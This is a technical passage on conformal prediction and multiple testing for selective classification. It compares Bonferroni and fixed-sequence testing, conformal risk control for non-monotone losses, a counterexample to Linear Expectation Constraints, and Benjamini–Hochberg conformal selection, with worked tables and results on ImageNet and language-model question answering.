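| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | p-value | Bonferroni (0.01) | Fixed sequence (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 4 (2.0%) | 0.026 | not certified | certified |
| 0.95 | 400 | 9 (2.3%) | 0.004 | certified | certified |
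| 0.90 | 600 | 17 (2.8%) | 0.006 | certified | certified |
| 0.80 | 750 | 26 (3.5%) | 0.028 | not certified | certified |
| 0.60 | 900 | 50 (5.6%) | 0.80 | not certified | fails, stop |

The lowest threshold certified is 0.90 with Bonferroni, which accepts 60% of the cases, and 0.80 with fixed sequence testing, which accepts 75%. Bonferroni also fails to certify the strictest threshold, which has the lowest observed error rate of the five, because 200 cases are too few for a test at the 0.01 level.

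Having few accepted cases at the strictest thresholds is a greater danger to fixed sequence testing. Suppose the grid began with an even stricter threshold that accepted 50 cases, all correct. Its p-value would be 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077, which is above δ = 0.05, so the procedure would stop at once and certify nothing. Certifying a 5% error rate at this δ requires at least 59 accepted cases, even if all are correct. Bonferroni, now with six thresholds and a cutoff of 0.0083, would still certify the thresholds 0.95 and 0.90. A compromise is to start the sequence at several points in the grid and divide δ among the starting points only.

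Angelopoulos and colleagues tested selective classification on ImageNet with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1. They used 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for validation, and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits. The grid had 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 1, and they left out any that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. With a grid this fine, Bonferroni makes each test much stricter. If a threshold accepts 3,850 of the 5,000 images, a test at the full δ allows up to about 14.3% of the accepted predictions to be wrong, while Bonferroni allows only about 12.9%. Across their experiments on various tasks, they found that fixed sequence testing had much more power than Bonferroni. They also derived bounds that hold at all thresholds simultaneously, without a grid of hypotheses to test, but these were even more conservative.

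A user with enough labelled data can avoid multiple testing. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that uses one labelled set to choose the most permissive rule that looks promising, then tests only that rule on a second set at the full δ. The exact bound applies because the rule is fixed before the second set is examined. However, each set is smaller, and the rule can be tested only once.

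### Bonferroni and fixed sequence testing in 2026

Balaji compared the two procedures using only 67 to 158 labeled calibration problems per model, with seven language models and three confidence scores. The target error rates depended on each model's error rate when it answered everything. With a target of three quarters of that rate and δ = 0.1, Bonferroni accepted 5% of answers on average and certified at least one threshold in 10% of calibration draws. Fixed sequence testing accepted 16% on average and certified at least one threshold in 28% of draws. It accepted more answers than Bonferroni for all 21 combinations of model and score at each of three targets.

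The advantage of testing thresholds in sequence depended on where the sequence began. Balaji fixed the thresholds on training data and skipped those expected to accept too few cases. Starting where the expected number of accepted cases was the smallest that could pass the test worked poorly, because a single error among those cases would end the procedure. When the target equalled the model's overall error rate, this start gave an average acceptance rate of 13%, compared with 21% for Bonferroni. Starting at a multiple of that number, with the multiple chosen by simulation before calibration, raised the rate to 39%.

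With more labels and a better classifier, even Bonferroni can be adequate. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and applied the exact bound to 315 prespecified rules, formed by combining five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes. With 1,000 calibration images, a 5% error target and δ = 0.05 for the whole family, the best rule accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those.

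That is well under the target, and the correction explains much of the gap. The rule accepted 846 calibration images with 15 errors. Its upper bound would have been 2.7% if it had been tested alone, but the correction for 315 rules raised this to 4.0%. The coarse grid also mattered, since the procedure could not try thresholds between its 21 points. With 500 calibration images, the same score accepted 80.6% of test images, and with 250 it accepted 70.8%. A score based on distances inside the network ranked errors less well and could not certify 5% with 250 images. The experiment used one trained network and one dataset, so the ranking of the scores may not carry over to others.

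### What the certificate covers

A certificate with α = 5% and δ = 0.05 means that, for at least 95% of calibration sets, either the procedure certifies nothing or the threshold it returns has a selective error of at most 5%. Other methods control the error only on average over calibration sets, and need no δ. The limit α applies to the error rate on future cases from the same distribution as the calibration cases, averaged over all the cases the classifier accepts. This is a long-run rate, so the share of errors in a single batch can exceed it.

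The certificate does not apply separately to each kind of case. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors may fall in one group, such as a single class of object, or patients of one race or sex. If 10% of accepted patients belong to a group in which half the diagnoses are wrong, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the others, the overall selective error is 5% and the certificate is still correct.

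The failure probability δ is taken over all calibration sets, including those for which the procedure certifies nothing and so cannot fail. If the procedure issues a certificate for a fraction q of calibration sets, the probability that an issued certificate is wrong may be as high as δ/q. Balaji tested this in simulations with known error rates. In one setting, with 78 calibration cases and a strict target, the Bonferroni procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The procedure was still valid because it failed in about 0.3% of all draws, below the allowed 10%. Most of the wrong certificates missed the target narrowly. In nearly all settings, their median selective error was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, or about 10.4% to 11.2% for a 10% target. Balaji recommends reporting how often a procedure issues a certificate alongside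 its acceptance rate. A hospital with a single calibration set cannot observe this frequency, but it can estimate it by simulation before paying for labels.

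## Bounding the average error among accepted answers

A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets usually allows a looser threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) showed in *Conformal Risk Control* how to obtain such a guarantee for any loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The selective error can rise, and attempts to control it with the same method produced a faulty theorem, a counterexample and several partial repairs between December 2025 and November 2026.

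### Conformal risk control

A loss is a number that says how bad the outcome is for one case. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on case i when the threshold is λ, and let B be the largest value a loss can take. Conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold λ̂ at which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The extra B stands in for the new case, whose loss is unknown and might be as bad as possible. If the cases are exchangeable and no loss ever rises as λ rises, the expected loss on the new case is at most α. (The strictest threshold must also give every case a loss of at most α, so that there is something to fall back on.)

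Suppose the loss is 1 when a bank's classifier accepts an application and decides it wrongly, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only withhold more applications, so it never increases this loss. With 999 calibration cases and α = 2%, the bank chooses the lowest threshold at which the classifier accepts at most 19 wrong answers on those cases, since (19 + 1)/1,000 = 2%. This controls the probability that the classifier accepts a case and gets it wrong, which is a different rate from the selective error.

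The proof compares λ̂ with λ*, the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. This threshold cannot be computed in practice.

1. λ̂ is at least as strict as λ*. Any threshold that passes with B in place of the new case's loss also passes with the real loss, which is no larger than B.
2. The new case's loss at λ̂ is therefore no larger than its loss at λ*, because losses only fall as the threshold rises.
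3. λ* depends on all n + 1 cases in the same way, whatever their order. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at λ* equals the expected average over all n + 1 cases, which is at most α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the method's expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the target α if losses are non-negative, cases are independent and a mild continuity condition holds. They tested the method on a network that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using the share of polyp pixels missed as the loss. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits.

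### A loss that rises and falls

Let A be 1 if the classifier accepts a case and 0 if it doesn't, and let W be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The selective error is E[WA]/E[A]. Multiplying by E[A], which is positive whenever the classifier accepts anything, gives

$$\frac{E[WA]}{E[A]}\le\alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E[(W-\alpha)A]\le 0$$

The ratio has become the expected value of a loss, (W − α)A, so conformal risk control with a target of zero seems applicable. The loss is 1 − α for an accepted wrong answer, −α for an accepted right answer, and 0 for a withheld answer.

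The table applies this to five cases, ranked from most to least confident, with α = 20%.

| Cases accepted | Last answer accepted | Its loss | Total loss | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0% |
| 2 | right | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | +0.8 | +0.4 | 33% |
| 4 | right | −0.2 | +0.2 | 25% |
| 5 | right | −0.2 | 0.0 | 20% |

The total is at or below zero when the classifier accepts one, two or five cases, and above zero when it accepts three or four. A stricter threshold lowers a case's loss from 0.8 to 0 if it rejects a wrong answer, but raises the loss from −0.2 to 0 if it rejects a right one. Step 2 of the proof therefore fails, because the new case's loss may be higher at λ̂ than at λ*, even though λ̂ is still at least as strict.

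In general, the method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, B. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed this by constructing an example with many bad thresholds, each with an independent chance of passing. Confidence thresholds tend to pass or fail together, so the expected loss should exceed the target by less with them.

Replacing each case's loss with its highest value over all stricter thresholds makes the loss monotone again. This fix is valid but useless here, because the method then accepts nothing. A right answer has a loss of 0 once the threshold is strict enough to withhold it, so its replacement loss is never below 0. Right answers therefore can't lower the total, and the total plus B is always positive.

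### Linear Expectation Constraints and the counterexample

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) used the linear form directly in *LEC*. Their method, Linear Expectation Constraints, picks the loosest threshold at which the total loss on the calibration set is at most −1. If the classifier accepts k calibration cases and gets e of them wrong, this condition becomes (e + 1)/k ≤ α. For a 5% target, 20 accepted answers without an error are enough, whereas the exact binomial bound needs 59 at δ = 0.05.

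The paper, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, states that exchangeability alone keeps the selective error at or below α. Its question-answering tests over 500 random splits were consistent with this. On the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, the language model OpenChat-3.5 had an average error of 4.97% with a 5% target. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, with the same target, LEC accepted 72% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, compared with 62% for the exact binomial bound. A two-model version passes a question to a second model when the first model's answer is not accepted. With a 5% target on CommonsenseQA, adding LLaMA-3.1-8B as the second model raised the acceptance rate from 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B alone to 33.9%.

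The proofs of both versions have the same gap. They set the new case's expected loss at λ̂ equal to the expected average loss over all n + 1 cases at λ̂. This is valid for λ*, which depends on all n + 1 cases in the same way. But λ̂ is chosen using only the n calibration cases, to make their total loss low, so the new case's loss at λ̂ tends to be higher than theirs.

In November 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, showed that the theorem itself is false. Three of them, including the first author, had also written the LEC paper. Their counterexample uses independent draws, α = 20% and 25 calibration cases. Whether an answer is right depends only on how its score ranks in the population:

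| Inputs, from most confident | Answers | Selective error if the classifier accepts down to here | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | all right | 0% | −0.02 |
| Next 10% | all wrong | 50% | +0.06 |
| Next 40% | all right | 16.7% | −0.02 |
| Last 40% | all wrong | 50% | +0.30 |

A threshold is safe if it accepts up to 12.5% of inputs, or between 50% and 62.5%. Suppose the calibration set contains 3, 1, 12 and 9 cases from the four bands, so that it has only one error from the second band where 2.5 would be typical. LEC can then accept 17 cases, two of them wrong, because 3/17 is below 20%. This puts the threshold inside the last band, on average at the point where the classifier accepts 64% of inputs and 22% of those answers are wrong. Calibration sets with too many early errors don't offset this, because LEC often accepts nothing when it uses them.

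Wang, Ye and colleagues used exact fractions to sum over all 3,276 ways 25 cases can fall into four bands. LEC finds a threshold for 46.0% of calibration sets and accepts 25.97% of new cases on average. The expected loss is +0.002078, and the selective error is 20.80%, above the 20% target. These results restrict the search to observed scores, as LEC's published algorithm does. The selective error is 25.0% if the threshold may lie between scores, as the paper's formula literally allows.

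An excess of 0.8 percentage points on an artificial distribution is little cause for concern. The same paper also reports tests of LEC on real questions, with four models, three datasets and five targets. The pooled error rate exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 combinations. Most of these excesses could be due to chance, but four, all on TriviaQA, had confidence intervals entirely above the target. The largest excesses occurred where acceptance rates were low. With a 5% target, Qwen2.5-7B answered 2.6% of the TriviaQA questions and got 7.3% of those answers wrong.

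### How far one case can move the threshold

In February, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offered a different way to complete the proof. It replaces monotonicity with stability, meaning that removing one case from the data changes the loss only a little.

By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Its expected loss therefore equals the expected leave-one-out average, which is computed by leaving out each case in turn, setting the threshold on the other n, and averaging the losses on the cases left out. Setting a single threshold on all n + 1 cases gives another average loss over the same cases. If this full-sample average is at most α, and the leave-one-out average exceeds it by at most β in expectation, then the expected loss on the new case is at most α + β. For monotone losses, conformal risk control has β = 0,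 which recovers the original theorem.

For selective classification, Angelopoulos studied the rule that picks the loosest threshold with at most a share α of wrong answers among the accepted calibration cases. Let K be the largest number of ranks by which this threshold moves when one of the n + 1 cases is removed. Only cases that the move passes over can change from accepted to withheld or back, and each changes the total loss by at most the larger of α and 1 − α. At most K cases lie on either side of the original threshold within reach of the move, so

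$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

K can be large. If α = 20% and only the second and third of ten ranked answers are wrong, the rule accepts all ten, since exactly 20% are wrong. If one of the last seven answers is removed, two of the remaining nine (22%) are wrong, and the only threshold that passes accepts just the first answer.

This example also shows a gap in another of the paper's results, which bounds E[K] by the expected number of ranks at which the running error rate is in a thin band just above α. The argument counts only the ranks that start or stop passing when a case is removed. Here only one rank stops passing, but the threshold also jumps over eight ranks that fail both before and after the removal, which the argument leaves out. Such jumps should be rare if the score ranks answers well.

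Angelopoulos estimated β by the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the calibration set with replacement and repeats the leave-one-out experiment on each. This estimate has no finite-sample guarantee. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% error target, the estimate was 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, accuracy on accepted images was just under 90% with the plain rule and slightly above 90% when the target was lowered by β. Learn then Test was more conservative, and its results varied more.

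### Dividing by the acceptance rate

The β in this bound is an excess in the expected loss, which is measured over all cases. To turn it into an excess in the selective error, divide by the acceptance rate. If E[(W − α)A] ≤ β, then

$$\frac{E[WA]}{E[A]} \le \alpha + \frac{\beta}{E[A]}$$

An excess of 0.005 in the linear loss adds at most half a percentage point to the selective error if the classifier answers everything, but up to five points if it answers only 10% of the time, because the same number of extra errors is spread over a tenth as many answers. The 7.3% error on TriviaQA corresponds to an excess of only 0.0006.

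The corollary for selective classification in Angelopoulos's paper omits this division and states that accuracy among accepted answers is at least 1 − α − β. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that the linear condition alone does not imply this, and a simple case shows that the corollary is false as stated. Suppose half of all answers are wrong at every score, so the selective error is 50% at any threshold. With a 10% target, the rule rarely gets past the first few ranks, and E[K] is below ten however large the calibration set is. With 10,000 calibration cases, β is therefore below 0.002, and the corollary gives a selective error of at most 10.2%. The corrected bound still holds, because the rule accepts only a handful of every 10,000 new cases and β divided by that rate is large. On ImageNet the correction is small, since 0.006 becomes less than 0.012 at any acceptance rate above one half.

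Dividing by the acceptance rate affects other repairs too. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove that, for independent cases and a fixed grid of m thresholds, conformal risk control exceeds its target by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), where n is the number of calibration cases. They also prove that the excess is of this order for some distributions. With 100 thresholds and 10,000 calibration cases, their bound on the excess is 0.018 for a loss with a range of 1, such as (W − α)A. At a 10% acceptance rate, that allows 18 extra percentage points of selective error.

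Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use a threshold only if it and every stricter one in the grid pass. This rules out thresholds that pass by luck when a stricter one fails. The grid has to start at a threshold that accepts some answers, because the rule requires a slightly negative loss and the loss is zero when nothing is accepted. With a 15% target, their average error was 14.3% on CoQA (conversational questions) and 13.8% on MedMCQA (medical questions). They claim control only in the limit of large calibration sets.

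Lowering the target in advance by the possible excess would restore an exact guarantee, but withholding every answer would not meet this stricter target, because it gives an expected loss of exactly zero. Aldirawi and colleagues therefore require that some threshold have an expected loss below the original target by the whole excess.

### Starting from a safe threshold

Wang, Ye and colleagues build their method around such a threshold, which they call a safe anchor. Its expected loss is at most −η, for a positive margin η. The margin of a threshold is its acceptance rate times the gap between α and its selective error. If α is 20%, an anchor that accepts 60% of cases with a selective error of 5% has a margin of 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.09. One that accepts 10% of cases without any error has a margin of 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02.

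The method starts at the anchor and considers only the next h calibration scores below it. Among these h + 1 thresholds, it picks the loosest with at most a share α of wrong answers on the calibration set, and it accepts nothing if none passes. For independent cases, the expected loss then satisfies

$$E[(W-\alpha)A]\le -\eta(1-q)+\frac{(1-\alpha)h}{n+1}$$

Here q is an upper bound on the probability that the anchor fails the calibration check, and it shrinks exponentially as n grows. The first term comes from new cases that score above the anchor. Because the anchor is fixed in advance, each such case contributes the anchor's negative expected loss whenever the method accepts anything. The second term comes from new cases between the anchor and the final threshold. By exchangeability, a new case has at most an h/(n + 1) chance of being among the first h scores below the anchor, and its loss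 there is at most 1 − α. If h is small enough that the right-hand side is zero or less, the selective error is at most α, because a bound of zero stays at zero when divided by the acceptance rate, whereas a small positive bound would grow.

One run on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B had a target of 20%, a margin of 0.0806 and 2,738 calibration cases. The formula allows h = 275, about a tenth of the calibration set. A second certificate, which follows Angelopoulos's stability argument more closely, allows 190. In the four-band counterexample, with 25 cases and a margin of 0.02, neither allows any expansion.

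The margin is unknown in practice, so the method estimates a lower limit for it on a separate labelled set, with failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to choose the anchor, the selective error is at most α on average over final calibration sets. If the average also includes the cases where the estimate fails, the limit rises to α + (1 − α)δ/p, where p is the acceptance rate. For α = 20%, δ = 5% and p = 50%, this limit is 28%.

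The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B at a 20% target, pooled over 100 random splits. Each cell shows the acceptance rate, then the error rate among accepted answers. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. Learn then Test used the Bonferroni correction and the same number of labels as the anchor method.

| Dataset | Anchor alone | Anchor method | Learn then Test | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
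| CommonsenseQA | 67.3%, 5.4% | 77.5%, 7.8% | 99.9%, 16.0% | 100.0%, 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3%, 2.6% | 99.9%, 4.7% | 99.6%, 4.6% | 99.9%, 4.7% |
| TriviaQA | 37.2%, 9.9% | 39.0%, 10.4% | 57.7%, 16.9% | 63.8%, 20.2% |

On CommonsenseQA the model got only 16% of all questions wrong, so it could have answered every one and met the target. The anchor method still withheld 22% of the answers. One reason is that the certificate has to hold even if every answer beyond the anchor is wrong, whereas 23% of them were. Another is that the experiment used the anchor with the largest margin. Using the loosest anchor that passed certification raised the acceptance rate to 99.97% on CommonsenseQA and to 53% on TriviaQA.

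TriviaQA was the hardest of the three datasets. The typical margin for Qwen2.5-32B was 0.0165, a fifth of that on CommonsenseQA, and allowed 45 extra ranks, compared with 279 on CommonsenseQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, an anchor passed certification in only 2 of 100 splits, and the method accepted 0.4% of answers overall, while Learn then Test accepted 28%. The stability certificate was never available on TriviaQA at the 20% target.

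Learn then Test accepted more answers than the anchor method in 51 of the 60 combinations of model, dataset and target, the same number in three and fewer in six. Its bound also applies to the threshold actually in use. Bounding only the average error was meant to withhold fewer answers, but so far the anchor method has usually withheld more than Learn then Test.

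## Conformal selection with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Conformal selection also controls an average error, but it sets a new threshold for each batch of cases, using the batch's scores and the calibration set. Jin and Candès developed it to shortlist drug candidates and job applicants. It keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below the target for any sample size, and does not need the safe anchor that a fixed threshold needed. The method computes a conformal p-value for each new case, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) to decide how many cases to select.

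### The procedure on ten p-values

Suppose a batch has m new cases, and call a case bad if the user doesn't want it in the selection. Each case has a p-value, and a small one is evidence that the case is not bad. BH with target level α has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with the limit αk/m.
3. Find the largest k at which the p-value is within its limit.
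4. Select the k cases with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no p-value is within its limit.

The table applies this to ten p-values with α = 0.2, so the limits rise in steps of 0.02.

| k | p-value | Limit | Within limit | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.06 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.08 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.10 | yes | yes |
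| 6 | 0.110 | 0.12 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 0.190 | 0.14 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.16 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.600 | 0.18 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.20 | no | no |

The sixth p-value is the last one within its limit, so BH selects the first six cases, including the fourth, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. The Bonferroni correction uses the same limit, 0.2/10 = 0.02, for every p-value and selects only the first case.

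The limits come from a rough estimate of the false discovery proportion. A bad case has a p-value of at most 0.12 with probability at most 12%, so if all ten cases were bad, about 1.2 of them would have p-values that low by chance. BH selects six cases at that cutoff, which gives an estimated proportion of 1.2/6 = 20%. For m cases, BH uses the largest cutoff t at which mt, divided by the number of cases selected, is at most α.

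Whether this estimate leads to a true bound on the FDR depends on how the p-values are related. Independence is enough, but conformal p-values are not independent.

### One calibration set for every p-value

The dependence is easiest to see in outlier detection. Bates and colleagues consider a reference set of inliers, such as legitimate bank transactions, and a batch of new transactions. The hypothesis for each new transaction is that it comes from the same distribution as the reference set. Its p-value is the usual conformal one, based on the rank of its score among the calibration scores. A false discovery is a legitimate transaction that the bank flags as an outlier.

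Every p-value in the batch uses the same n calibration scores. If the calibration set happens to contain too few high scores, all the new transactions look more unusual than they are, and all their p-values are too small.

Bates and colleagues showed that the p-values of any two inliers have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, this is about 0.001. Even correlations this small can invalidate a test that adds up evidence over the whole batch. Fisher's combination test, for example, adds the logarithms of the p-values to check whether the batch contains any outliers. If there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases, and both numbers are large, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%, because the correlations over all the pairs together quadruple the variance of the sum. For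 one in ten calibration sets, the false alarm rate is above 70%.

BH tolerates this dependence because it is positive in a specific sense, which statisticians call positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Call a condition on the p-values increasing if raising some of them can never make it false, as with "at least five p-values exceed 0.1". The p-values are PRDS on the inliers if, for every inlier i and every increasing condition A, the probability

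$$P\big((p_1,\dots,p_m)\ \text{satisfy}\ A \mid p_i = x\big)$$

never falls as x rises. Loosely, when one inlier has a large p-value, the others tend to be large too, and when it has a small one, they tend to be small.

A false selection adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, where R is the number of cases selected. Under PRDS, when an inlier has a p-value small enough for BH to select it, the other p-values also tend to be small, so R tends to be large and 1/R small. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH keeps the FDR at or below α under PRDS. Fisher's test has no denominator like R to offset the dependence among p-values.

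In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that conformal p-values are PRDS. They add the score of one inlier, case 1, to the calibration set. For every other new case i, they define Cᵢ as the number of scores in this enlarged set that are at least as large as the score of case i.

1. The counts Cᵢ don't depend on which of the n + 1 scores belongs to inlier 1. Its rank is equally likely to take any value whatever the counts are, so p₁ is independent of them.
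2. The actual p-value of case i is (1 + Cᵢ)/(n + 1), minus 1/(n + 1) if Cᵢ includes inlier 1. That happens exactly when Cᵢ ≥ (n + 1)p₁.
3. If p₁ rises while the counts stay fixed, this subtraction applies to fewer cases. The other p-values can then only rise or stay the same, which is what PRDS requires.

Bates and colleagues also found that BH is stricter than it needs to be. If a share π₀ of the new cases are inliers, the FDR is at most π₀α, because the estimate behind the limits treats every case as an inlier. Storey and colleagues had proposed estimating π₀ from the number of large p-values, since most of these belong to inliers:

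$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1+\#\{j : p_j > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}$$

BH then uses the level α/π̂₀. In the table of ten, two p-values exceed λ = 0.5, so π̂₀ is 3/5 = 0.6. The level rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and BH selects seven cases instead of six. This correction can fail for PRDS p-values in general, but Bates and colleagues proved that it is valid for conformal p-values if λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). Both guarantees hold on average over calibration sets.

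### Hypotheses about an unseen outcome

A bank that tests for outliers can observe everything about a transaction, and whether the transaction is an outlier is a fixed fact. For a selective classifier, the hypothesis is "this answer is wrong", which depends on a label nobody has seen. Jin and Candès treat such a hypothesis as a random event. Each new case has a known input X and an unknown outcome Y, and the case is bad if Y is at most some threshold c. In drug discovery, Y might be how strongly a compound binds to a protein. For a classifier, Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c = 0.

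The threshold c can differ between cases. For example, a doctor looking for patients whose cholesterol will be higher next month than it is today could set c to each patient's current level. The method works even if the records of past patients lack that first measurement, but c must not depend on the calibration data.

The method needs a score V(x, y) that is monotone, meaning that it never falls as y rises. One example is the residual score y − μ(x), where μ(x) is the outcome that a model predicts. The steps are:

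1. Compute Vᵢ = V(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for every calibration case, good or bad.
2. For each new case j, compute V̂ⱼ = V(Xⱼ, cⱼ), with the threshold in place of the unknown outcome.
3. Compute the p-value, which here counts small scores instead of large ones:

$$p_j = \frac{1+\#\{i \le n : V_i < \hat V_j\}}{n+1}$$

4. Apply BH to the m p-values at level α.

A random number breaks ties between scores. A small p-value means an outcome as low as cⱼ would be unusual given the model's prediction for case j.

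To see what this p-value guarantees, suppose that someone revealed the true outcome Yⱼ. The true score Vⱼ = V(Xⱼ, Yⱼ) is exchangeable with the calibration scores, so the p-value computed from it, p*ⱼ, is at most t with probability at most t. If case j is bad, then Yⱼ ≤ cⱼ. Because V is monotone, Vⱼ ≤ V̂ⱼ, and so p*ⱼ ≤ pⱼ. Therefore

$$P(p_j \le t \ \text{and case } j \text{ is bad}) \le P(p^*_j \le t) \le t$$

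An ordinary p-value satisfies the stronger condition that P(pⱼ ≤ t) is at most t given that the hypothesis is true. The p-values here can badly violate this condition. Suppose 10% of a classifier's answers are wrong, and pⱼ is roughly the share of calibration cases that are wrong and have higher confidence than case j, as with the clipped score below. Among wrong answers, pⱼ is then spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so the conditional probability of a p-value below 0.05 is 50%. The joint probability that an answer is wrong and has a p-value below 0.05 is only 10% × 50% = 5%.

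The joint bound is enough for FDR control because only cases that are both selected and bad count as false discoveries. But a single p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong.

### Why the FDR stays below the target

Each case that is selected and bad adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so the FDR is a sum of m terms:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\sum_{j=1}^{m} E\left[\frac{1\{j \text{ is selected and bad}\}}{R}\right]$$

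It is enough to show that each term is at most α/m. Jin and Candès prove this bound by changing the p-values in ways that leave the selection the same whenever case j is selected and bad.

1. Replace pⱼ with p*ⱼ, which is no larger. Lowering a p-value that is already below BH's cutoff doesn't change which cases BH selects.
2. Add case j's true score to the calibration set, and recompute every other p-value as the share of these n + 1 scores below V̂ for that case. The p-values above pⱼ stay the same. Those below it stay below it, and BH had already selected those cases.
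3. Let r be the number of cases that BH would select if p*ⱼ were zero. This number depends on the n + 1 scores but not on which of them belongs to case j, and case j is equally likely to have any rank among them. BH selects case j only if p*ⱼ ≤ αr/m, which has probability at most αr/m. It then selects r cases in total, so the term for case j is at most (αr/m)/r = α/m.

The r cancels because BH's limits grow in proportion to the number of cases selected. This proof requires exchangeability and no tied scores. Jin and Candès give a separate proof for independent draws that uses PRDS after replacing only pⱼ with p*ⱼ.

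The second step shows that a new case that is selected and bad can be added to the calibration set without changing the selection. The proof of Linear Expectation Constraints lacked this step, and adding the new case could change that method's threshold.

### A plain reading of the rule

Jin and Candès recommend a "clipped" score when the user only wants to know whether the outcome exceeds c. Let s(x) be a confidence score and M a very large number. The clipped score is

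$$V(x,y) = M\cdot 1\{y>c\} - s(x)$$

The constant M gives every right calibration answer a score above every V̂ⱼ = −s(Xⱼ), so right answers never add to the count in the p-value. The p-value is therefore one plus the number of wrong calibration answers with higher confidence than the new case, all divided by n + 1.

Let W(t) be the number of wrong calibration answers with confidence of at least t, and A(t) the number of new cases with confidence of at least t. BH then accepts answers down to the lowest new score t at which

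$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDR}}(t) = \frac{1+W(t)}{n+1}\times\frac{m}{A(t)} \le \alpha$$

The first factor estimates the probability that a case is wrong and scores above t. Multiplying by m gives the expected number of such cases in the batch, and dividing by A(t) gives their share among the accepted answers.

Suppose there are 999 calibration cases, 9 of them wrong with scores above t, and 500 new cases, 100 of them above t. The first factor is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1%, so about 5 of the 500 new cases should be wrong and above t. That is 5% of the 100 cases above t, so with a 5% target the classifier can accept all 100 answers.

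Linear Expectation Constraints gives the same number if the calibration set and the batch have the same acceptance rate. If 200 calibration cases are above t, its estimate is (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. Conformal selection differs only in using the acceptance rate of the new batch.

### A threshold for one batch

If only 50 of the 500 new cases were above t, the estimate would be 10%, and the classifier would need a different threshold to meet the 5% target. The calibration data and the confidence of any particular answer would not change. Whether conformal selection accepts an answer therefore depends on the other cases in its batch, whereas a certified threshold applies to each input separately.

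With a batch of one case, the guarantee is much weaker. A(t) and m are both 1, so the rule accepts the answer if its p-value is at most α. The rule then limits only the probability that an answer is accepted and wrong. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong and the score is unrelated to correctness. With a 10% target, the rule accepts about a third of cases, and 30% of those answers are wrong. The FDR is still 10%, because two thirds of the batches have no accepted answer and count as zero. In a batch of 1,000, the estimate would be close to 30% at most thresholds, and the rule would usually accept nothing. A certified threshold is a better choice for a hospital that diagnoses patients one at a time.

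Another problem is that BH can reverse earlier selections when cases arrive in sequence, as Liu, Xi and colleagues point out in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*. With α = 0.1, BH selects a single case with a p-value of 0.1. If a second case arrives with a p-value of 0.2, the limits become 0.05 and 0.1, and BH selects neither. A company can't easily withdraw an interview or undo an experiment on a compound. In simulations with 500 arrivals, rerunning BH after each one reversed an average of 5 to 14 selections, depending on the prediction model.

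Liu and colleagues avoid reversing selections by giving the cases weights γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to at most 1. The method selects case j if pⱼ ≤ kαγⱼ, where k is the largest number for which at least k cases meet this condition. New arrivals can raise k but never lower it, so a selected case stays selected and an unselected one may be selected later. Liu and colleagues proved that the FDR is at most α after every arrival. But in an endless sequence the weights have to shrink towards zero, which makes it harder to select later cases.

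### Simulations, job applicants and HIV compounds

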